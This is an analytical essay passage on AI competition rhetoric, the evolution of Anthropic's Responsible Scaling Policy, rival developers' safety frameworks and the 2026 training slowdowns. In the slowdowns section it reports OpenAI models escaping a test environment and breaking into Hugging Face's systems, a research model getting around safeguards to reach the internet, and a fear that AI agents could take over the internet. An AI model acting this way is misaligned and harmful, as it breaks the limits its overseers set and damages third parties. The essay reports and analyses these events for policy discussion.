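| Description | Who hears it | What they might do if they believed it |
|---|---|---|
| A private forecast that a rival will release a model in June | The developer's directors | Shorten testing, or accept the loss of some customers |
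| "America Must Win the AI War", a newspaper advertisement addressed to President Trump in 2025 | American officials | Buy more military AI and remove safety rules |
| The same advertisement | Chinese officials | Start a crash programme, or stop listening to colleagues who want guardrails |
| The July 2026 statement that nobody can easily slow down alone | Governments | Build ways to check on a joint slowdown |

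The advertisement needs two rows because a speaker can't choose who listens. Werner makes this point about AI companies, which aimed their lobbying at American officials although the Chinese leadership could hear it too.

Each entry in the last column is a guess until somebody supplies evidence. Race talk is likely to have the most effect on hearers who know little about the competition and have a lot of power to act. The developer's directors see their sales figures every week, so calling their market a race probably changes little. Chinese officials can likewise study American export rules and military budgets. But a member of Congress who has never worked on technology may know little about Chinese AI beyond what lobbyists have said, and can vote on a ban on state laws the following month.

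Another test is whether people who hear talk of a race act as if they believe it. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) recounts how the government that wrote the AI Action Plan angered American national security experts by letting Nvidia resume selling certain AI chips to China. The government later allowed conditional sales of a more powerful chip, the H200. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. Officials who share David Sacks's idea of victory see selling chips as part of winning. But if the government expected whichever country reached superintelligence first to dominate the world, it would be unlikely to help its main rival get there.

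The test doesn't tell a strategist to hide bad news. It can show how to report the same facts with less harm. Consider two sentences that an American developer might publish:

- "We are in a race with China that we cannot afford to lose."
- "Chinese developers are about six months behind us, and we would accept a joint limit on training if inspectors could check it."

A Chinese official who believes the first sentence has a reason to hurry, because the developer will not stop. If the official believes the second sentence instead, they learn that the lead is short and a deal is possible, and can take this to colleagues who favour guardrails. The second sentence could still do harm, since investors might dislike it and a Chinese developer might speed up on learning how small the gap is. It would be worthless if the developer who made the statement did not intend to accept the limit, and rivals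 who suspected this would ignore it.

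## Reading a plan: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Rivals and legislators are likely to read a developer's safety policy more closely than almost anything else it publishes about competition. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. GovAI counts 11 companies that have since adopted similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. Anthropic has revised its policy several times, and has twice changed what it says it will do if its rivals are less careful.

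### The promise of 2023

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A program that only plays chess was at level 1. The best models of the time appeared to be at level 2, because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not yet useful to someone building a weapon. Level 3 included models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic left level 4 undefined. Each level required stricter safeguards than the one below it, and Anthropic promised to stop making its models more capable, or to delay releasing them, whenever its safeguards did not meet the requirements for a model's level.

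Anthropic's summary of the policy, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, describes it as a set of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting" and calls the promise to pause perhaps its most notable aspect. The company expected the promise to give staff an incentive to solve the safety problems, because they could not build the next model until they did. It also hoped its rivals would adopt the same standard. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still used strong wording, describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

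A week after the first version came out, METR, then called ARC Evals, published general advice on writing such policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) discusses the danger that careful developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It suggests an escape clause, under which a developer could sometimes go past its own limits if it met these conditions:

1. It believed that the risk from other developers' continued work was unacceptably high.
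2. It had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation.
3. It kept working with governments on immediate limits for every developer, itself included.

The developer would also have to admit to its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe, describe the danger as immediate, and answer for its decision to continue. An executive who has to tell the authorities all this will not blame a rival without good reason. The clause therefore treats competition as a planning constraint, and the developer must justify relying on it each time.

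Anthropic put an escape clause in a footnote, whose history GovAI traces. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, was broader and covered rivals that were merely less careful. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case it would also press the US government to regulate. The promise to pause was therefore never unconditional, but people had to read the footnotes to learn this.

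### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. The two differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and tests of how its models behave. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that nobody will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the developer's models. The argument has to cover teams backed by powerful states and the developer's own chief executive. A company could do everything in the first column and still be unable to make that argument.

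Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. Like the strategists, it argues that if a careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. As a forecast, this claim is compatible with descriptive realism.

GovAI observes that Anthropic changed its starting point for future safeguards without weakening any already in place. Before, it started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them only if its rivals do the same or it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, because it then keeps the weaker safeguards, whereas before it would have kept the strong ones.

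The new policy also replaces METR's kind of disclosure with a written analysis in the Risk Report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Anthropic must include this analysis if it concludes that AI systems like its own are imposing a high risk, but justifies continuing partly because its own models add little to that risk. It must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and set out the benefits of continuing. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument that its models add little risk plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and the trust that helps choose the board must both approve the report.

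A published analysis is easier for outsiders to check than a private warning to the authorities. But METR would have let a developer continue only if it had first exhausted the alternatives, whereas Anthropic only has to report the steps it took, however small.

### Three promises about competitors

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, has an appendix containing three competitor-contingent commitments, which bind Anthropic only if its competitors meet a stated condition. The table summarises them.

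| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it does |
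| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises applies when Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, which is the situation it used to justify the new policy. The promise to match careful competitors also lapses if even one of them is careless. If each of four competitors independently has an 80 percent chance of being able to argue that its risk is contained, the chance that all four can is only 41 percent.

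Still, the promises count against the suspicion that Anthropic would keep going regardless of what its rivals did. A developer that promises to slow down when it is well ahead, and to be as careful as its rivals when they are all careful, can't use competition as an excuse in those two cases. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky says that this part of the policy signals the company's intentions but does not solve the coordination problem. He thinks it would be rash to promise more, because a developer can rarely tell how good its rivals' safeguards are.

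Both promises to delay depend on the term "highly capable", which means that a model has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February. In April it explained that the pace of AI progress has to double, not just the productivity of researchers. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and become three times as efficient at using it, a ninefold gain, then doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain in one year. In July the company added that the threshold is not met if AI tools only keep progress steady while other sources of progress slow down.

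On 9 November 2026 Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day it said that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the expected direction of the company's research. But "highly capable" describes a model, so readers cannot tell from these statements whether either promise to delay now applies. If Anthropic expects to finish such a model soon, whether its promise to delay when ahead applies depends only on how close its competitors are.

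Version 3.0 also left some readers unsure whether the company could pause in other situations. Anthropic (2026) said in its April log of changes that it could pause "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate", and that this had always been true. The current version adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where none of the three promises applies. So Anthropic presents a unilateral pause as possible. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in late November. But Anthropic hasn't promised to pause in these other situations, so a rival deciding whether to slow down can't rely on it to do so.

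### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky judges safety measures by how much risk they remove per unit of "business pain". He says he doesn't value business goals for their own sake, but he thinks a policy that badly hurts a company's business for a modest gain in safety will provoke a backlash and lose credibility.

His standard works well if risk falls gradually as developers do more, but it can mislead if only a large effort would be enough. Suppose one measure costs $1 million and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, while another costs $100 million and lowers it by 20 points. The cheaper measure removes five times as much risk per dollar, but if the risk starts at 25 percent, it still leaves 24 percent. Karnofsky knows he is taking a side on this. He doesn't believe the world will either adopt dramatically better safety measures or face near-certain disaster, so he thinks small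 improvements are worth having.

His evidence comes from trying to carry out the old policy. It got Anthropic to protect its models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) related to chemical and biological weapons. Many departments had to cooperate on this, and he doubts they would have without the policy, though he is not sure the result was worth the effort. But the company had no realistic way to protect its models from state-backed thieves in time. He concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

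Anthropic now publishes such goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. One was to build a system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who look for them in return for rewards. Anthropic was only moderately confident of doing this by 1 January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal on 6 October. This supports Karnofsky's view, although Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had succeeded.

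Karnofsky argues against rigid promises on the grounds that nobody can write the right conditions in advance. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its level 3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping people build weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. METR's escape clause had assumed that a developer would at some point be able to announce an immediate danger, but Karnofsky now expects that a company that paused on such inconclusive evidence would seem to be crying wolf. He has very little confidence that he could define beforehand when a pause would be wise, because that depends on the politics of the moment and on who would believe the evidence.

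Karnofsky had hoped policies like this one would help build a consensus for strong regulation. In his experience, officials care a lot about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, and in February he saw no regulation close to requiring a pause. He also thinks a company in the lead has more influence, just as people take an offer of a draw more seriously from a player who is winning.

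He argues that developers aren't in a prisoner's dilemma because some companies would exploit a rival's pause, but players in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same. To rule one out, he would need evidence that those companies would rather have everyone race than have everyone stop. He may have it, but he chose not to name the companies. His point is a good argument against a unilateral pause, but it doesn't show whether those companies would accept a coordinated one.

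### What the critics said

Many critics felt that Anthropic had broken a promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. If the promise had depended on rivals all along, he argued, the policy should have made that plain. Karnofsky answered that in his own writing he had always presented such policies as a route to regulation and had generally mentioned escape clauses. He accepted that the complaint was probably partly true, but was surprised at how few people could say exactly who had promised them what.

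The published record mostly favours the critics. Anthropic had used the words "unilaterally" and "commitment", and supporters had presented such policies as a kind of pause. One post, *RSPs are pauses done right*, describes a hopeful scenario in which developers cannot build larger models until researchers understand how the existing ones work. But *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* pointed out before the rewrite that the policy did not strictly require a pause, and called the company's presentation of it misleading. After the rewrite, a board member contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Supporters and critics of the change thus understood the old policy in much the same way.

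Another critic objected to treating weak political will as outside developers' control. Legislators learn what is possible partly from AI companies, so a company that calls a pause unrealistic makes one less likely. The critic wanted Dario Amodei to say publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. The objection resembles G. A. Cohen's complaint about people who cite their own choices as facts. GovAI makes the milder point that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it.

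A defender of the policy replied that publishing risks and inviting outside reviewers was already a way of campaigning for regulation. Others doubted that voluntary reports would stop anyone. Anthropic has since asked for more. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would include limits on the speed of AI development. It met only part of the critic's demand, because it still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

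A third objection concerned the word "cautious" in METR's worry that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. A critic replied that if a cautious developer speeds up to keep pace with a reckless one, people should stop calling it cautious. The same objection applies to Anthropic's warning that "responsible developers" would lose their influence if they paused. They deserve the name only if they keep behaving responsibly after deciding not to pause. Anthropic can answer by pointing to what it still does differently, but it has to keep providing that evidence.

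Finally, a critic cited the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI against Karnofsky's claim that no regulation was close to requiring a pause. Under the code, a developer may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. The critic added that every major developer had agreed to comply, but Meta refused to sign. The code does contain a rule for when to stop, so Karnofsky's claim was too broad. But each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so one that wants to continue can choose lenient criteria. How much the rule restrains developers will depend on how strictly European officials review those criteria.

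GovAI's reviewers disliked the new policy at first but changed their minds. They saw three choices for Anthropic. It could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other safeguards. They preferred the third, because a company relying on the escape clause would be tempted to understate how much risk its own models added. They had also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, so they saw the change as a smaller loss than others did. They worry that other developers will copy the weaker promises without the added openness.

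Karnofsky considered waiting until Anthropic needed its escape clause. He leans against the idea but doesn't think it would obviously have been wrong. Waiting would have kept some pressure on Anthropic to meet its old targets, but it would also have prolonged the pressure he describes inside the company to find that its models were not yet dangerous.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserve the right to do

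Other developers also make some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is looser. Both companies revise these documents, so the comparison applies only to the editions named here.

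| Developer | What rivals must do | What the developer may then do | What it must disclose or show |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release a system with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards | Relax its own safeguards, but keep them stronger than the rival's | That it has made the change, and that overall risk does not meaningfully rise |
| Google DeepMind | Fail to adopt similar protections | Decide not to adopt some of its recommended protections | Nothing specific to this decision |
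| Anthropic | Nothing, since the stronger measures are only recommendations | Follow its own plan | A comparison with rivals, if it relies on the risk they pose to justify going on |

OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check, because it applies only after an event that outsiders may be able to confirm. It also limits a race to the bottom by requiring the company to stay safer than its least careful rival. If several developers adopted the same rule, though, each could still relax its safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the least careful company. Anthropic's promise to slow down when it is well ahead addresses a different problem, a leader that keeps citing competition after leaving its competitors behind.

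### The six questions

The table scores version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy on the questions this reference began with.

| Question | What counts in its favour | What counts against it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who competes? | Anthropic attributes the problem to developers' decisions, not to "the race" | It names no competitor and doesn't describe what any of them wants | Partial |
| Which rules sustain the competition? | It recommends that outside bodies judge developers' safety arguments, and that countries align their rules | It does not discuss antitrust law or investors' claims | Partial |
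| What is feasible? | It says it may pause even when no promise requires it | It writes "cannot" where it means that a promise would be unwise | Partial |
| What do the numbers say? | It defines its threshold for automated research in numbers | It doesn't estimate what a delay would cost or how rivals would respond | Fail |
| What does the planner contribute? | It will admit when its models pose significant risks, even if rivals' models do too | It doesn't consider how its own releases speed up its rivals | Partial |
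| What follows from the description? | It tells rivals that it will match them if they are all careful | It also tells them that it will not promise to stop alone | Mixed |

The policy does better than the Treasury Secretary's remark that "the Chinese won't pause", because Anthropic describes what would change its conduct. The policy's worst failure is its lack of numbers. The argument for dropping the old promise depends entirely on how much influence a careful developer would lose by pausing and how much more dangerous its rivals would then be. Anthropic could reasonably keep some of its estimates secret and still publish a range. A future Risk Report may supply some of these numbers, since the company has to compare itself with its competitors whenever it relies on them to justify continuing.

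The feasibility score depends on what Anthropic means by "cannot" when it writes of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It had presented some of them as unilateral commitments for more than two years, so it was clearly able to make such commitments. It may have been unable to keep them without a long pause. Karnofsky quotes RAND as saying that the highest level of security is not currently possible. That limits what engineers can build, but a company can still decide not to train a dangerous model it can't yet protect.

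The Responsible Scaling Policy comes close to addressing Anthropic's own contribution to the race. If Anthropic relies on its rivals' risks to justify going on, it has to compare its capabilities with theirs, but it doesn't have to ask whether its last model led a rival to hurry the next one. Adding that question to the Risk Report would take little work, and the answer would help the public judge whether Anthropic is responding to competitive pressure or helping to create it.

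### Rewriting one sentence

The sentence with "cannot" could be more useful if it named the actors, dated the constraint, gave the evidence and said what would lift it. A version with invented companies and figures might read:

> Until 30 June 2027, we will not promise to hold back models that can automate AI research until we can protect them from state-backed thieves. We think there is an 80 percent chance that Company A or Company B would release a similar model within four months of our stopping, because each matched our last three releases within that time. We will make the promise if both companies publish the same one and outside evaluators can check it, or if Congress requires it of all developers.

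"Will not" shows that Anthropic is making a decision. Because of the date, the company has to return to the question even if nothing else has changed. Nobody can test the 80 percent directly unless Anthropic stops, but anyone can look up when the rivals released their models. A reader might object that the rivals were responding to Anthropic's releases and would have taken longer without them. That argument would be useful, and nobody could start it from the original sentence.

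Lawyers might object to the offer in the last sentence. The subscribers who sued four AI companies in September cite public statements as evidence of an illegal agreement, and an open invitation to named rivals could look like stronger evidence. The company could reduce this risk by addressing the offer only to Congress, but its rivals would then have less reason to respond.

Karnofsky would probably object that the rewritten sentence creates another rigid promise, because the two companies might meet the condition when a delay would do more harm than good. Anthropic could instead promise to reconsider within 30 days after they meet it, and to publish its decision with reasons. This would give rivals less assurance than a promise to delay, but they would know when to expect an answer.

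## Checking the plan against events: the slowdowns of 2026

The claim that competition rules out slowing down is a prediction, and later events can count for or against it. In January 2026 Dario Amodei dismissed the idea of substantially slowing AI. By December his company and its main rival had both delayed some of their work. Whether this shows he was wrong depends on exactly what he claimed and how large the delays were.

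### The claim in January

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that "the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company does not build it, others will build it nearly as fast. Even if every company in democratic countries slowed down, by agreement or by law, he wrote, authoritarian countries would keep going. He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop, given the value of the technology and the lack of any way to enforce a deal.

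These are forecasts about companies and governments, and they could turn out to be false. Amodei also wrote that AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor, or even learned to control fire. That is naturalization, and it does not support his conclusion, because someone could agree that people were always going to build AI and still think they could take thirty years instead of three.

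In the rest of the passage, however, Amodei saw a path to "a slight moderation" in which democratic governments deny autocracies advanced chips and the machines that make them. This would give democratic countries a lead of a few years. They could use part of it to build AI more carefully, with a common legal framework to handle the race between their own companies. Elsewhere in the essay, he allowed that much stronger action might become right if better evidence of imminent, concrete danger emerged.

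His claim is hard to test because he did not say what "substantially" meant. A two-year worldwide slowdown would contradict it, but a two-week delay at one company would not, and most of what happened in 2026 was much closer to the two-week delay.

### From June to December

In June Anthropic published a post about having the option to slow down. According to Fudan University, the company proposed that leading developers set up a way to slow or pause frontier model training together, under strict limits, to gain time for safety research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He also signed the July employees' statement. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports critics' immediate objection that the companies were asking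 Washington to stop work they could in theory stop themselves.

Less than three weeks later, OpenAI did pause some of its work, announcing the decision on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In July its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In August it could not rule out that a new model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety framework. A few days before the announcement, Anthropic had maintained that it did not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

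OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Sam Altman then told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

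On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident had also convinced him that a more capable group of AI agents, if no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards but added that pacing did not mean stopping. In an interview described in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves.

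OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model got around its safeguards and gained access to the internet. On 30 November, OpenAI and Anthropic both made announcements. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research on making future models more capable.

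| Delay | Length | What stopped | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned run | Training by trial and error on its newest models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI, September | 20 September to 1 October | Training and testing of its most capable models | A model had gained access to the internet |
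| Anthropic, November | At least six weeks | Pre-training of its next model | Better security and alignment, with no incident behind the decision |
| Anthropic, from November | 14 days after each frontier model | Use of the new model to improve later ones | A first step towards a speed limit |

On 30 November, OpenAI announced a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, asked developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it.

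### How much the delays slowed

At least one of these companies was speeding up its work while they talked about slowing down. In January Amodei wrote that AI was already substantially accelerating Anthropic's work on its next systems, because it was writing much of the company's code. In September he added that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, was starting to happen at Anthropic and across the industry.

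Stopping for six weeks might do little to offset such an acceleration. Suppose AI has doubled a company's speed, so that in a year it makes progress that used to take 104 weeks. If it stopped all its work for six weeks, it would still make 92 weeks' worth, or 77 percent more than before. It would have to stop for half the year to get back to the old pace.

Anthropic stopped only some of its work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effects. In the median case, the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would cause a longer delay if Anthropic kept it up, because it recurs with each new model and slows how quickly one model can help build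 the next. He estimates that it would put off AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. His estimates are very uncertain, and his group wants a far longer slowdown, but he calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible".

Amodei measures the delay against a different standard, the gaps between competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead but a trivial part of the time the world has to prepare. In January he was writing about the technology as a whole, so the November delay does not show that anyone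 has "substantially" slowed it.

### What Amodei wants before going further

Amodei's larger proposals depend on other people. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Compliance with any agreement with authoritarian governments would also be hard to verify. In November he added that the United States should maintain export controls while it seeks China's cooperation. He would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not describe what evidence would convince him.

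Amodei's proposed waiting period gives a rough idea of how much competitive pressure he thinks there is. He wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days on its own. If safety requires 60 to 90 days, Anthropic is waiting roughly a sixth to a quarter of the time needed. Some of the gap may come from ordinary caution about an untried method, since Anthropic calls its version an experiment. But Amodei could easily say how much of it comes from fear of losing ground, and that would be more informative than calling a pause infeasible.

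### Three ways to read the delays

The constraint may never have been as hard as people claimed, or it may have been real in January and loosened during the year. The delays may also be too small to support either explanation. The table lists what we would expect to find in each case.

| Evidence | Never as hard as claimed | Real, then loosened | Too small to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and cost | Long delays turn out to be cheap | Delays get longer as their cost falls | Delays are shorter than the usual gap between rivals |
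| Rivals' responses | Rivals slow down too, or gain little by carrying on | Rivals become willing to slow down after some identifiable change | Rivals have no time to respond |
| Market position | Companies that are behind delay as readily as leaders | A company delays only once it can afford to | Nobody's position changes during the delay |
| Law | Companies delay without any new law | Delays follow new rules or official support | No law has yet required a long delay |

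#### Was it ever as hard as claimed?

OpenAI's August pause is the best evidence that competition did not force developers to keep going. If competition had left them no choice, OpenAI is the developer that should have continued, because it was behind. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts OpenAI's revenue for the second quarter at $6.7 billion, with an operating loss of $12.3 billion, and Anthropic's revenue at more than $11.5 billion. Investors were already disappointed with OpenAI's growth. Its closest rival had just declined to pause, and no law or agreement required OpenAI to pause.

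But OpenAI had unusual reasons to stop. Its models had broken into another company's systems, and several senior safety staff had left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety group Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused. A company that pauses to keep its staff may be protecting its competitive position. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui reports that in September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan so it could serve existing ones. A company with more demand than it can meet loses less in the short run by delaying its next model.

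Some people quoted in the Yicai article suspected that developers might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, and outsiders could not easily tell a safety delay from a failed run. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post had a similar doubt about Anthropic's delay, suggesting that the company might have just finished pre-training one set of models and been about to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay announced so publicly. Embedded evaluators could settle this by confirming when Anthropic had originally planned to start the run.

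Neither company has published what its delays cost. OpenAI wrote only that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The figure should include the revenue the new model would have added during the delay and the value of any customers who left for good. Yicai reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, or about $7.5 billion every six weeks. Anthropic keeps most of that during a delay because it still sells its existing models. If the next model would have raised revenue by a tenth, a six-week delay would cost about $750 million in added revenue, before counting lost customers.

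OpenAI did publish one running cost. Monitoring its riskiest models adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A rival that does not monitor its models avoids this expense, so it is a measurable form of competitive pressure. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its computing it monitors. If it were a quarter, monitoring would add 5 percent to the company's total computing, which would hurt a company losing billions of dollars but would hardly force it to stop.

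#### Did the pressure ease?

Some conditions did change. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that American companies had made it harder for Chinese developers to train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. If Chinese developers were falling behind as a result, American companies had less to fear from a delay. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October the Trump administration was also setting up its first system for policing developers of superintelligence. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents and with recommending industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

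The timing fits OpenAI poorly, since it first paused in August, before any of these government measures. The September antitrust suit also made it legally riskier for companies to slow down together. At the end of November, Amodei estimated that American companies were still only a few months apart, so the pressure they put on one another had not obviously fallen.

A better explanation is that the danger rose. Both reasons Amodei gave in September concern what AI systems could do, not his rivals. In January he had written that stronger action would depend on stronger evidence of danger, and the Hugging Face incident provided some. A developer can decide to slow down because it expects to lose less by doing so or because it has become more afraid of continuing. In the two-developer example, too, raising the risk of disaster was enough to change the game, even with the same prizes.

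This matters for how strategists describe their plans. If Anthropic delayed because the danger had grown, then it could have delayed in January despite the competition, but did not yet think the delay was worth what it would lose. Amodei could have written, "We think we would lose more than we would gain from a six-week delay, and we would change our minds if a model attacked somebody outside a test." Readers would then have known in January what might change the plan, and could have argued about whether to wait for an attack.

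#### Were the delays too small to test it?

This is the most convincing reading for the claim Amodei actually made. Customers do not usually change suppliers because an unannounced model is delayed by six weeks, and a rival can hardly plan, train and release a new model in that time. Anthropic's delay will not reach six weeks until the end of December at the earliest. None of the delays shows what investors would do if a developer fell six months behind, or whether the Chinese government would slow down if American companies did.

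The delays do count against a stronger claim that people often make, that no developer can slow down at all on its own. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks while it was behind, and Anthropic delayed a major training run without an incident forcing it to. An executive who says "we cannot slow down" in 2027 will therefore have to explain how much slowing down would be too much.

A better test would be a delay of four to six months, longer than the usual gap between American companies, by a developer that was not in the lead and had not just suffered an accident. Its directors would write down beforehand how many customers they expected to lose and when they expected rivals to release their next models. No company is likely to delay just to run this test, but one that has to delay for another reason could publish its forecasts and, six months later, the results.

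Rivals have begun to share one kind of useful information. In November Pachocki published the record of OpenAI's pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. He suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, "responding in kind", published his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

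That is a cooperative response to a rival's gesture, though publishing a graph is a much smaller concession than delaying a model. Loss is also an incomplete measure because, as Kaplan explains, it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to write code and solve problems. So a developer could stay under a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

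### Who should set the pace?

The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks the companies should not be the ones to decide how fast to go. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is probably sincere, but observes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public" and argues that every one of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic.

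A call for common limits is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity when it comes from the market leader, because the leader stays in front if every company slows down equally. A company that delays alone gives its rivals a chance to catch up, so Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence than the September essay that Karpf was reviewing. The delay is not conclusive, because a short one is less risky for a leader than for anyone else, and a reputation for caution may help the company sell its shares.

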